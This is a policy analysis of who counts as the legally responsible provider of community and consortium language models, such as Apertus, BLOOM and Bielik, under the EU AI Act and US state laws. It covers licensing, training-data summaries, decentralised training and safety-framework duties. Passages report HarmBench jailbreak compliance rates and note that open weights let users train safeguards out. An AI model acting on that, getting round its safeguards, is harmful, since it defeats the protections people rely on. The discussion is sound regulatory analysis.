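Three sources give different answers for Apertus. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the institute. AIAL's table lists the Swiss AI Initiative. EPFL's announcement, *Apertus 1.5*, credits the release to EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. These bodies are closely connected. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the two universities created the institute, which operates the initiative. *SNAI Membership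 & Partnerships* (Rieckhoff, 2025), a notice by a member of ETH's AI centre, describes the institute as a partnership between the two universities' AI centres.

None of these descriptions shows that the institute is a legal person separate from the universities. If it isn't, the Commission could still write to the contact address in the summary, but it would presumably have to fine ETH Zurich, EPFL or both. The coordinator rule doesn't specify which university is responsible when two lead together. This gap would matter mainly if the universities disagreed about correcting or withdrawing the model.

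The Apertus summary also leaves the field for an authorised representative unfilled, with the template's instruction still in it. A provider based outside the EU may have to appoint such a representative. Switzerland is outside the EU, so whether Apertus's provider must appoint one depends on whether the model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

AIAL lists OpenLLM France, the community that built Luciole, as the model's provider. *Lucie-7B* (2025), a page by France's public supercomputing agency GENCI about an earlier model, describes OpenLLM France as a community led by the company LINAGORA. Under the Commission's rule, LINAGORA would be the more likely provider. AIAL's entry may just be shorthand, as its entry for Apertus evidently is.

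So far these are the projects' own choices or AIAL's labels. AIAL reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries. The office is probably not prioritizing summaries that name a slightly wrong body.

### BigScience and BigCode under the same test

Neither BLOOM nor StarCoder appears in AIAL's collection, so their likely providers have to be worked out from how the projects operated.

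Hugging Face is the best candidate for BigScience's provider. It led the workshop, supplied many of the full-time staff and had final authority, which makes it a coordinator on almost any definition. The main argument against this is that BLOOM carries BigScience's name, and a court might accept that BigScience was itself an "other body" with its own identity. But the workshop has since disbanded and could no longer publish a summary or answer a letter, so the Commission would have a strong practical reason to choose Hugging Face, at least if BLOOM's release counted as commercial. The French state supplied the supercomputer but neither published the model nor commissioned it.

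BigCode is a harder case because Hugging Face and ServiceNow convened it together under a research collaboration agreement. StarCoderBase is just under the usual compute threshold, but a larger successor would raise the question of who the provider is. The Commission could treat whichever company ran the release as the coordinator. It could also treat both companies as providers, since both had the model developed and BigCode was the name of their joint project. EU data-protection law would treat companies in this situation as joint controllers, who must agree on how to divide their responsibilities, but the AI Act has no equivalent for providers. The cautious course would be for the companies to name one of themselves as the provider in the summary and confirm this in their agreement. The hundreds of outside contributors are very unlikely to count as providers, because they neither ran BigCode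 nor released its models.

### Groups that have no legal form

A volunteer collective with no legal form might still be an "other body", but the Commission would have trouble enforcing anything against it. Such a group often can't open a bank account or sign a contract in its own name, although national laws differ. To find someone who could answer and pay, the Commission would probably look for an individual. The person who uploads the weights from a personal account is the most exposed, because they helped to develop the model and published it under their own name. The organisers who decided on the release are the next most exposed.

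The Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with no turnover could still be fined up to €15 million. But fines must be proportionate, and a volunteer who released one model without any commercial purpose would have a decent argument that the Act doesn't apply at all. A large fine on such a person is improbable. More realistically, one volunteer would have to write the copyright policy, describe training data that other people collected, and deal with the Commission.

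Contributors can also become liable through ordinary contracts. In Germany, for example, someone who signs a contract in the name of an association without legal personality is personally liable under it. A volunteer who rented a GPU cluster for an unregistered collective could therefore owe the whole bill.

An American case provides a rough precedent for suing the group itself. Ooki DAO was an online collective that ran trading software through votes by holders of its digital tokens. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued it, and in 2023 a federal court in California held that it was an unincorporated association and a "person" under commodities law. The precedent is limited because nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO and the case concerned a financial statute, but it suggests that a group may be liable even if it isn't registered.

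Incorporating is the simplest remedy. When EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022, it was still a community on a Discord server. Under a law like the AI Act, an authority would have had to decide whether that community counted as a body, or else name its leaders. Since early 2023, EleutherAI has had a nonprofit corporation that can publish models, sign agreements and answer letters. This makes it easy to identify a provider, and the corporation would normally pay a fine from its own assets rather than its members' savings, though legal clarity wasn't EleutherAI's stated reason for incorporating.

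Joining a foundation, as RWKV did, doesn't necessarily make the foundation the model's provider. Foundations that host open-source projects often hold the project's trademark, which would count towards making the foundation the provider. But if the developers train and release the model on their own, the foundation hasn't developed it or had it developed. A project that wants its host to be the provider should have the host publish the model and agree in writing to take that role.

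A consortium whose members are already legal persons needs to decide which of them will publish the model, but it does not need to create a new legal person. OpenGPT-X's grant agreement assigned tasks to its partners, so it could easily have assigned publication too. PLLuM's contracts went further and gave the results to a single owner.

### How the American definitions differ

The American laws rely on the word "person". New York and Illinois define it to include groups acting in concert, but California's SB 53 does not define it. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included the phrase "acting in concert". A developer could argue that the legislature dropped the phrase to exclude loose groups. The state could reply that the phrase was unnecessary because "person" ordinarily covers associations.

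The difference could affect how compute is counted. Suppose ten independent institutions each did a tenth of a 2 × 10^26 FLOP training run. In New York, the group would exceed the 10^26 threshold. In California, if a court didn't accept the group as a person, each institution could argue that it had used only 2 × 10^25. That argument would be weak for a coordinator that had started and directed the whole run, because SB 53 covers a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. No community-governed project is close to this scale, so the gap is theoretical for now.

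### People who modify the model later

Someone who adapts a released model usually becomes a provider under the AI Act only if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This rule applies only to people who are separate from the original provider and aren't acting on its behalf. If the provider trains the model further, or has someone else do it, the Commission treats the result as the same model. BigCode's extra Python training for StarCoder would be an example.

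In a project that anyone can join, it can be hard to tell whether a contributor is acting separately from the project. Suppose a regular EleutherAI volunteer fine-tunes Pythia at home and posts the result. The European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made a modification, citing fine-tuning through an API (an online interface), where the weights can stay with the original provider. Because Pythia's weights are open, the volunteer has full control over a copy, which suggests that the modification is separate from the project, especially if the volunteer posts it on a personal account. Posting it on EleutherAI's account would suggest that it is part of the project.

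The Polish projects show how little the threshold covers. SpeakLeash built Bielik v3 on Mistral 7B. If nobody outside Mistral can estimate the compute used to train the original, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP applies. An 11-billion-parameter model reaches that threshold after training on roughly 500 billion tokens. In its summary, SpeakLeash ticks the box for "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens", a range too wide to show whether Bielik is above the threshold.

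PLLuM-12B is almost certainly below the fallback threshold. The model card describes further training of existing models on a dataset of about 6.7 billion words. Even at three tokens per word, which is a high estimate, one pass through that text would take about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, only 4% of the threshold. AIAL nevertheless classes PLLuM-12B as a new model, and the ministry published a summary. Both providers may have had other reasons to think they were covered, or may simply have preferred to comply.

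If the original model carries systemic risk, a modifier who passes the threshold also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. The fallback threshold in that case is a third of 10^25 FLOP, more than half the compute used for the first Apertus 70B, so very few volunteer groups could cross it by accident.

The rule has a gap when many groups modify a model one after another. Five groups could each add 10% to a model's training compute, far below the one-third threshold. The final model would have had at least 50% more training than the original, but none of the five would be its provider, and the original provider wouldn't have to document their changes. The Commission says its approach to modifications may change as technology and the market evolve.

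### Hosts and donors of computing time

The Commission says that if one party develops a model and uploads it to another party's repository, the developer is the provider. Hugging Face therefore isn't the provider of models that other people post on its site. It may still be responsible for BLOOM because it led BigScience.

The guidelines give no example of a compute donor, but the definition of a provider seems to exclude most of them. BLOOM and Lucie-7B were both trained on France's Jean Zay supercomputer, but supplying machine time is neither developing a model nor publishing one. The Swiss supercomputing centre is a little closer to being a provider, because EPFL's announcement names it among the three institutions that released Apertus 1.5. A funder can become a provider, whatever the size of its grant, if it commissions a model and publishes it under its own name, as the Polish ministry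 did.

### Training spread over the internet

Training on computers owned by many different people looks like the hardest case for a law that needs a named provider. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation uses several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, so there is no new question about who is responsible. In decentralised training, a community supplies the computers and no central organisation coordinates the work.

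Both arrangements use data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data and the sites periodically combine their changes. This used to require extremely fast connections, but newer methods cut the communication by a factor of up to 500, which makes ordinary internet links usable. By mid-2025 the startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had each trained models of around 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents. The sites training Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

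These runs were less decentralised than the name suggests. Kryś and colleagues put INTELLECT-1 in the decentralised category, but they also say that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised. They say a network can remain centralised because copies of the model synchronise through a single server, or because an organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. The second matters more in law because it gives the authorities an organisation to name as the provider. Prime Intellect launched INTELLECT-1 and released it under its own brand, so the company would be the obvious provider of a similar model above the compute threshold. A 10-billion-parameter model reaches that threshold when trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The people who lend GPUs to such a run are in much the same position as donors of supercomputer time.

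Nous Research's later network, Psyche, keeps the shared record of a training run on a blockchain instead of a company's server. This removes one central machine, but someone still has to create the run and choose the model and data.

A fully peer-to-peer network would be different. Kryś and colleagues describe a design in which computers join without anyone's approval, check one another's work by cryptographic proof and carry on if some of them drop out. Such a network might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". There would still be several people to consider:

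- **Whoever started the run.** This person is the natural target in California, where initiating the training of a large enough model is sufficient. Under the AI Act, starting a run isn't enough without publication.
- **Whoever published the result.** With data parallelism, every site has a complete copy of the weights, so any participant could be the first to upload them. Someone who had supplied 1% of the compute could become the provider of the whole model, which is an odd result, but the alternative may be that there is no provider. If the uploader was anonymous, the Act would apply to someone whom nobody could find.
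- **The participants together.** They might be an "other body" in Europe or a group acting in concert in New York. Both labels are a stretch for strangers whose computers only exchanged data automatically.
- **Whoever wrote the network's software.** Writing a general tool for training isn't the same as developing a particular model, so this person probably has no duties unless they also ran or released it.

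Some designs would split the model itself between machines so that no participant has to hold all of it, which would make an early leak less likely. Kryś and colleagues consider it an open question whether such designs can work with equally little communication.

Decentralised training is a bigger problem for governments trying to detect a training run in progress than for the legal definition of a provider, which doesn't depend on where training took place. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most monitoring and enforcement proposals assume that frontier training takes place in identifiable data centres, but the ability to detect it physically could erode within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Decentralised training also makes compute thresholds harder to apply, since somebody has to add up the computation done by every machine to know whether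 the model has crossed one.

Volunteers could plausibly supply enough compute to reach the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on donated computers, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak and passed 10^18 operations per second. Kryś and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't translate directly to AI training because the workloads are very different. But even at 1% of that speed, a network would reach the threshold in about four months. University researchers ran Folding@home throughout, and if an AI project copied that arrangement, the Commission could easily identify the coordinator.

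## Which duties remain for a free, open model, and can a public consortium meet them?

The provider of an open model below the systemic-risk threshold has fairly light duties under the EU's AI Act. It must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Swiss consortium behind Apertus has done both, and has also produced much documentation and testing that the Act doesn't require. But its latest summary has gaps, and a form that people must accept before downloading the newest model could disqualify it from the open-source exemption.

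### What the exemption removes

A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption does not have to:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation for the authorities to request
- prepare separate documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own systems
- appoint an authorised representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

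The European Commission reasons that an open release already makes much of this information public. But the weights don't reveal what text a model was trained on or how its developers handled copyright, so the copyright policy and the training-data summary are still required.

To qualify, the provider must use a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only clause, a cap on the number of users or a separate licence for commercial use disqualifies the provider. The Commission does accept narrow, proportionate safety restrictions, so use-restricted licences are harder to judge. The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and usage information that covers at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations and technical requirements. A decent model card covers most of this information.

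The exemption saves a fully open project less work than it might seem. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the first Swiss models, describes their architecture, data, training, evaluations and energy use in more than a hundred pages, and this covers much of what the authorities could ask for anyway. A project outside the EU may benefit more from not having to find and keep a representative there.

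### When a free model counts as monetised

The exemption covers only models that the provider doesn't monetise, and the Commission reads "monetise" broadly. Monetising includes charging for the model, letting academics use it free while companies pay, making users buy support before they get access, and offering the model only on the provider's own website with paid access or advertising.

Optional paid services are allowed if the free model remains fully usable without them. The Commission also allows premium versions with extra features. A nonprofit could sell training courses or technical support to pay its staff, but it couldn't charge companies for a licence.

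The same test applies to commercial partners. According to *Apertus*, EPFL's announcement of the first release, the telecoms company Swisscom contributed to the project and offered the model to its business customers. That shouldn't affect the exemption, because anyone could download the same weights from Hugging Face without going through Swisscom. That reasoning wouldn't cover an exclusive deal. Arrangements like Swisscom's also make it harder to argue that a release falls outside the Act because it isn't commercial.

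The Commission's rule on personal data is easier to break by accident. If people must provide personal data to get the model, the Commission treats that like monetisation, unless the data serves only the model's security and brings no financial gain. To download Apertus 1.5, users must log in to Hugging Face and agree to share their email address and username with the developers, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model card for the smaller version.

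On a plain reading, requiring an email address to download the weights puts the exemption in doubt. The consortium could reply that the Commission permits user verification as a safety measure, and that it earns nothing from the addresses. But it would have to show that it collects them strictly for security, and keeping in touch with users wouldn't qualify. If it lost the exemption, it would need an EU representative, and its summary doesn't name one. Removing the form would be an easy fix. I don't expect a large penalty over an email address, but the rule also matters to other projects that make users fill in a form before downloading weights.

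### How the two remaining duties work

EU copyright law generally allows people to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. Website owners usually reserve it with robots.txt, a file that lists which automated crawlers may visit which pages. A provider must explain in its copyright policy how it finds and respects these opt-outs. Research organisations have a separate exception that opt-outs don't limit, but a university that releases its model for commercial use would be taking a risk by relying on it.

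A chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers what the policy should contain. Its main measures are to keep a written policy, restrict the crawling of pirated material and respect opt-outs, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Signing doesn't prove compliance. A provider that doesn't sign must tell the AI Office what it does instead, and may receive more requests for information. For a small project, signing might be less work than explaining its own approach.

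Providers of models released before August 2025 don't have to retrain them to remove data if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify what they couldn't fix. The exemption matters for older community models, whose makers may no longer have the computing time or the people to retrain them.

For the training-data summary, providers fill in a six-page form from the Commission. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe its three parts:

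1. General information: the provider, the model, and the types and approximate amount of data.
2. Data sources: public datasets, private datasets, material the provider crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
3. Processing: how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Providers that collected data online must also name the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If they train the model further after release, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A workshop that has disbanded and stopped training its model would not need to make these updates.

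### How Apertus's developers handled the data

Most web datasets combine crawls from many years, and their makers respect, at most, the opt-outs in place on the day of each crawl. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its 2019 articles would still be in the data. Apertus's developers also applied later opt-outs to the older crawls.

They ranked websites by how much text each contributed, took the top million English and top million non-English domains, and fetched the robots.txt files that were still reachable in January 2025. If a site blocked any of the AI crawlers on their list, they deleted its pages from all the crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

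The method goes further than checking permissions once, but it misses some objections. The developers treated a site as usable if they couldn't find its robots.txt file, and they didn't check sites outside the two lists. An author can't opt out this way if someone else's website hosts a copy of the work.

The developers protected personal data in a more basic way. They searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced them with markers. This pattern matching won't recognise a name or a medical history. The developers also skipped mathematical text and computer code, because too many harmless strings there look like personal data.

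To stop the model from reciting what remained, the developers used a training method called Goldfish loss. Normally a model learns to predict every token in a text. With Goldfish loss it gets no training signal for about one token in 50:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here xᵢ is a token, Gᵢ is 0 if the developers have hidden it from the calculation and 1 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens not hidden. The developers use the 50 tokens before each token to determine whether to hide it, so the same tokens are hidden each time an identical passage appears. To recite 500 tokens, the model would have to guess about ten that it never learned to predict in that passage. If it guessed each correctly half the time, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

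Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by planting passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the model the start of each passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the original, with 1 being a perfect match. Passages planted 128 times scored about 0.18, practically the same as passages left out of the training data.

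The exceptions were the 22 of 10,672 test passages that scored 0.7 or more. All came from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Many slightly different copies of these texts are online, and even a changed line break alters which tokens are hidden, so the model could learn from one copy the tokens that were hidden in another. It could presumably memorize widely copied copyrighted works, such as song lyrics, in the same way. In its public summary, the Swiss National AI Institute says the method "disables verbatim memorization" of sequences longer than 50 tokens, which is too strong a claim given the consortium's own results.

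### What the precautions cost

The best evidence on performance comes from a test of licence filtering. For post-training, the developers used only datasets whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use. To measure the effect, they trained two versions of an unfinished 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on a standard collection of instructions, one with the licence filter and one without, and ran both on 13 tests.

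Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the average score fell from 0.443 to 0.417. Those figures seem to be a mistake, because they match the results for a single test of social bias. The average of all 13 scores in their table fell from 0.466 to 0.435, or about 7%. Two versions of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, account for the whole drop, and the score on the stricter version fell from 0.513 to 0.253. The other 11 scores hardly changed on average. The filter may have removed examples that taught the model to answer in the exam's format, in which case the loss of actual ability would be smaller than 7%.

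The opt-outs probably didn't hurt the model's performance much either. Before post-training, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus averaged 67.5% on tests of general language understanding, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. The tests are fairly easy, though, and the models differ in many other ways.

After post-training, Apertus averaged 61.8% on reasoning and following instructions, compared with 75.1% for Ai2's much smaller OLMo 2 32B and 83.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. OLMo 2 is also fully open, so publishing the data can't fully explain the gap. Some users called Apertus "unusable" within weeks (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*), although it passed four million downloads in its first year.

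### Values and safety tests

The AI Act doesn't require safety testing for a model of Apertus's size. The consortium did some anyway and wrote down the values it wanted the model to follow.

The Swiss AI Charter has 11 articles on matters such as preventing harm, using verified facts and keeping humans in control. The developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents and used answers only from the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Agreement averaged 97.3%, excluding neutral answers. Few people would object to a chatbot being accurate and respectful, so the survey is better evidence that the charter contains nothing offensive than that it captures particularly Swiss values.

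To apply the charter, the developers collected about 73,000 politically or morally contested prompts and had several models answer them. Another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, used the charter to rate each answer from 1 to 9. The developers then trained Apertus towards the highest-ranked answers. The public project therefore relied on a Chinese company's model to interpret Swiss principles, but it published those principles and the instructions it gave Qwen.

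The safety results were mixed. HarmBench tests how often a model complies with harmful requests, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Direct requests | With jailbreaks written by people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 10.3 | 36.2 | 31.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B (Ai2) | 9.7 | 25.1 | 22.5 |
| EuroLLM 22B (European consortium) | 5.3 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Teuken 7B (OpenGPT-X) | 53.3 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 24.7 | 41.6 | 38.8 |

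Apertus's developers chose not to try to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They argue that anyone with the weights can train safeguards out, so whoever runs the model as a service should add filters. That argument is reasonable when it comes to determined attackers, but the approach gives little protection when a small organisation runs the model without a filter.

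The developers trusted cleaning the data before training more. They scored documents in nine languages for toxicity and removed the most toxic 5% in each language. But their classifiers screened for bigotry, violence and abuse, so a calm technical document on making a weapon could easily pass. The developers also tested the model by hand for help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages, and found nothing they thought should delay the release.

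### What changed in Apertus 1.5

In July 2026 the consortium released Apertus 1.5, after training the larger of the original models on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller on another 4 trillion. The new models accept images and audio, can reason before answering and handle inputs four times as long as the originals could, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), an announcement by Public AI, the nonprofit service that hosts them internationally. The Swiss AI Charter is now called the Apertus Charter.

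The extra training also brings the larger model closer to the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimated that the original 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, 17 trillion tokens would take about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and roughly 5 trillion more tokens would take the model past the threshold. Public AI expects Apertus 2 within "months, not years".

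The consortium has a plan for people who want their data removed. It updates the filters it applies to training data and promises new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to replace their copies every six months but can't make them do so.

Its public summary for version 1.5 runs to eight pages and lists the main datasets by name, with links. It also has some weaknesses:

- **Old opt-outs.** The pre-training data runs to April 2026, but the developers reused their January 2025 list of robots.txt files. A website that opted out in between may still have its text in the data. This is the most serious problem, since respecting opt-outs is a legal duty.
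- **Missing details.** The institute ticked "yes" for using crawlers and for creating synthetic data, but explained neither.
- **Uncertain licences.** The institute says it excluded licences that require users to share their own work on the same terms, yet it lists a speech dataset partly under such a licence. Several image collections come from the web, and a permissive licence on a collection doesn't necessarily cover each picture in it.

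The institute also ticked "no" for having signed the Code of Practice, so the AI Office may want a fuller explanation of these points.

### How the published summaries compare

Outsiders can spot these problems because the consortium published far more than most companies do. Open Future's opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without a meaningful summary. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively in January 2026 and found five summaries across all providers.

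Their archive at the AI Accountability Lab has since grown to 80 summaries, and they have graded 64 of them against 242 criteria. "Transparency" covers whether a summary is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether people can find it, understand it and act on it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias (company) | A+ | A+ |
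| Apertus | Swiss public consortium | A | A+ |
| Luciole Base | OpenLLM France (company-led community) | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public consortium | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face (company) | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash (nonprofit) | B+ | C+ |
| PLLuM-12B | Polish ministry | B+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
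| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

All six graded summaries from public, nonprofit or community projects are among the first 13 on the lab's list. The grades measure the quality of a document, not whether the provider obeyed copyright law, and Apertus 1.5 got an A+ for usefulness despite the outdated opt-outs. Its transparency grade was one lower than the first version's.

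Openness about data seems to matter more than who runs the project. Two companies, Pleias and Hugging Face, did well, while DeepSeek and Microsoft did badly even though they gave away the weights of the models in the table.

AIAL also lists 46 models, all made by companies, that it thinks need a summary but for which it couldn't find one. They include a model from ServiceNow, which co-led BigCode, and Cohere's Tiny Aya, a relative of the community-built Aya.

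Ai2, EleutherAI, EuroLLM and OpenGPT-X appear on none of the lab's lists, so the lab has neither found a summary from them nor accused them of omitting one. They may still have published summaries. Some of their models are too small to need one or have until August 2027 to comply, and the nonprofits may consider themselves outside the Act. But if Ai2's releases count as commercial, any large OLMo model it has released since August 2025 should already have a summary.

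### Could a project with less money do the same?

Apertus is an unusually well-funded example. The Swiss supercomputing centre committed more than 10 million GPU-hours to the wider programme, and the governing board of the federal universities added money. The technical report lists about a hundred people, including two advisers from a law firm. Apertus may therefore show only what public institutions in a rich country can do.

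Most of that money went on building a model, and any project of that size has to pay for computing. The summary itself adds little to the cost for a project with open data, because its developers already needed a list of datasets to publish the data, and filling in the form is mostly copying. SpeakLeash, whose volunteers trained an earlier Bielik model on a public supercomputer, earned the same grade for transparency as Apertus 1.5. OpenAI and Google have far more money and did worse, so money doesn't decide the quality of a summary.

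The copyright policy takes more work. Somebody has to check licences, keep the opt-out list current and answer complaints, and even the Swiss consortium fell behind on the list. Smaller projects can reuse the filtering code and toxicity classifiers the consortium published. Its promise of new weights twice a year is harder to copy, because keeping it takes permanent staff and regular access to a large computer. People who ask a project to delete their data may reasonably expect such updates, though the AI Act doesn't require them.

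Publishing training data also increases a project's legal risk, because rightsholders can search the dataset for their work and sue over what they find. A company that describes its data as "publicly available text" gives them much less evidence. A volunteer project with no legal budget may worry more about lawsuits than about the paperwork.

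## Which company duties break down without a company?

A community project that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would cross both the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the American thresholds. It could meet more of the resulting duties than one might expect. It could not monitor how people use the model or take back every copy, but neither could Meta, because those problems come from releasing the weights. Shared governance can also leave nobody with the authority to stop a training run, guard the unreleased weights or send an incident report at short notice. Most projects could fix that by giving a few named people those powers in advance, but this wouldn't help a project that has already disbanded or a training run on strangers' computers.

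| Duty | Problem caused by open weights | Problem caused by shared governance |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the Commission | None | The partner running the computers may know the figures before the coordinator does. |
| Safety framework | Users can remove the safeguards it relies on. | Named managers may have no power over other institutions' staff. |
| Evaluation | Testers must assume that attackers will retrain the model. | Volunteers may lack the time and expertise, and a public project struggles to keep dangerous results private. |
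| Outside audits | None; access is easier | Many outside experts may also be contributors. |
| Securing unreleased weights | None; the duty ends at release | Copies sit at several institutions or on volunteers' machines. |
| Monitoring | The developer has no record of use on other people's computers. | Reports may reach a channel that nobody has to read. |
| Incident reports | The developer often can't reconstruct what the model did. | It is unclear whose knowledge starts the clock and who files. |
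| Protecting whistleblowers | None | Volunteers and partners' staff may not count as employees. |
| Withdrawal | Downloaded copies remain. | Nobody may have the power to take down the official copy quickly. |

### The rules and who has signed up to them

Most of these duties come from the EU. *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents "without undue delay". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands these duties into the ten commitments of its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the chapter is the best guide to what the Commission would expect of any provider.

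The American laws would add few duties for a project with annual revenue below $500 million, mainly reporting incidents and, in California and Illinois, protecting certain employees who raise concerns. Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028, but only for large developers.

According to the European Commission (2025), any provider of a general-purpose model may sign the Code, and the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. In September 2026 the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone. Ai2, EleutherAI, SpeakLeash and the Swiss National AI Institute were not on that list or the Commission's April list. Their absence is weak evidence about their attitude to safety, because none of them is known to have a model that the safety chapter would cover.

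LINAGORA's signature is the closest to one by a consortium. The company leads OpenLLM France, which describes itself as a consortium of nine official partners supported by twelve associates. The signature commits only LINAGORA, so if another partner held the training data or ran the cluster, LINAGORA would need a separate agreement to make that partner cooperate.

### Telling the Commission

The amended text on the European Commission's page *Article 52* requires a notice within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold.

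The notification rule assumes that somebody plans the computing in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the lawmakers' reasoning that training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A consortium using a public supercomputer fits that description quite well. The most likely failure there is that the engineers know the expected compute but the coordinator's office, which has to send the notice, doesn't. The consortium agreement could require the engineers to give the office that information.

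A training run on donated computers has no fixed allocation of computing power, because machines join and leave. Its organiser could still add up the work done so far and forecast when the total will pass the threshold. If the project never sends a notice, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk, and it must publish a list of such models.

Signatories must also approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release. A project that takes the full two weeks to notify therefore has up to six weeks to approve its framework after learning that it will cross the threshold. A group that decides everything by consensus should probably start drafting earlier.

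### A safety framework with named managers

The framework describes how a provider will test its model and decide whether the risks are acceptable. It must set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has put a template in the public domain, so a project without lawyers doesn't have to write a framework from scratch.

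Naming the responsible people is harder because the Code assigns much of the responsibility to a "management body", which it defines as "a corporate organ appointed pursuant to national law". An unregistered collective has no such organ. A nonprofit with a board has less trouble meeting the definition. The Code also accepts oversight by "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)", and a consortium's steering committee could plausibly qualify.

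Small and medium-sized enterprises have lighter duties. They may have one board member oversee the risks instead of a committee. At larger providers, the executive who monitors the risks must be separate from those in charge of research, but this apparently doesn't apply to smaller ones. Smaller providers may also put less detail in the report they send the AI Office on each model.

Community projects may not qualify as small enterprises. The EU's usual definition covers any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form, but generally excludes one in which public bodies hold a quarter or more of the votes. A small nonprofit could therefore qualify, while a consortium of state universities might not, even with a small budget. A nonprofit that describes itself as economically active to claim the relief for small enterprises would also weaken any argument that its releases aren't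 commercial.

A named risk manager also needs the power to act. At a company, the head of research can order a team to stop. In a consortium, one university may prepare the data while another trains the model on a third institution's computer, and none of them employs the others' staff. To give the risk manager that power, the partners would have to agree in writing that the manager can pause training and block the release.

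Temporary projects may also end before their duties do. Signatories must reassess the framework at least every 12 months after release and keep technical documentation for ten years. BigScience ended at about the time it released BLOOM, so it would not have existed when the first review was due. OpenLLM France's public funding was for two years. A project like these would have to transfer its duties, and some money, to a lasting institution before releasing a model.

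Open weights create a difficulty separate from shared governance. A provider must leave a safety margin for the chance that people will get around its safeguards, and anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards with further training. A framework that relies heavily on the model refusing harmful requests would therefore be unconvincing, whether it was written by Meta or by a volunteer.

### Testing the model, and finding outsiders to check

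Under the Code, a provider must test for four risks in particular: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its testers must be as skilled as a realistic attacker. For an open model, that means trying to retrain it as well as using clever prompts.

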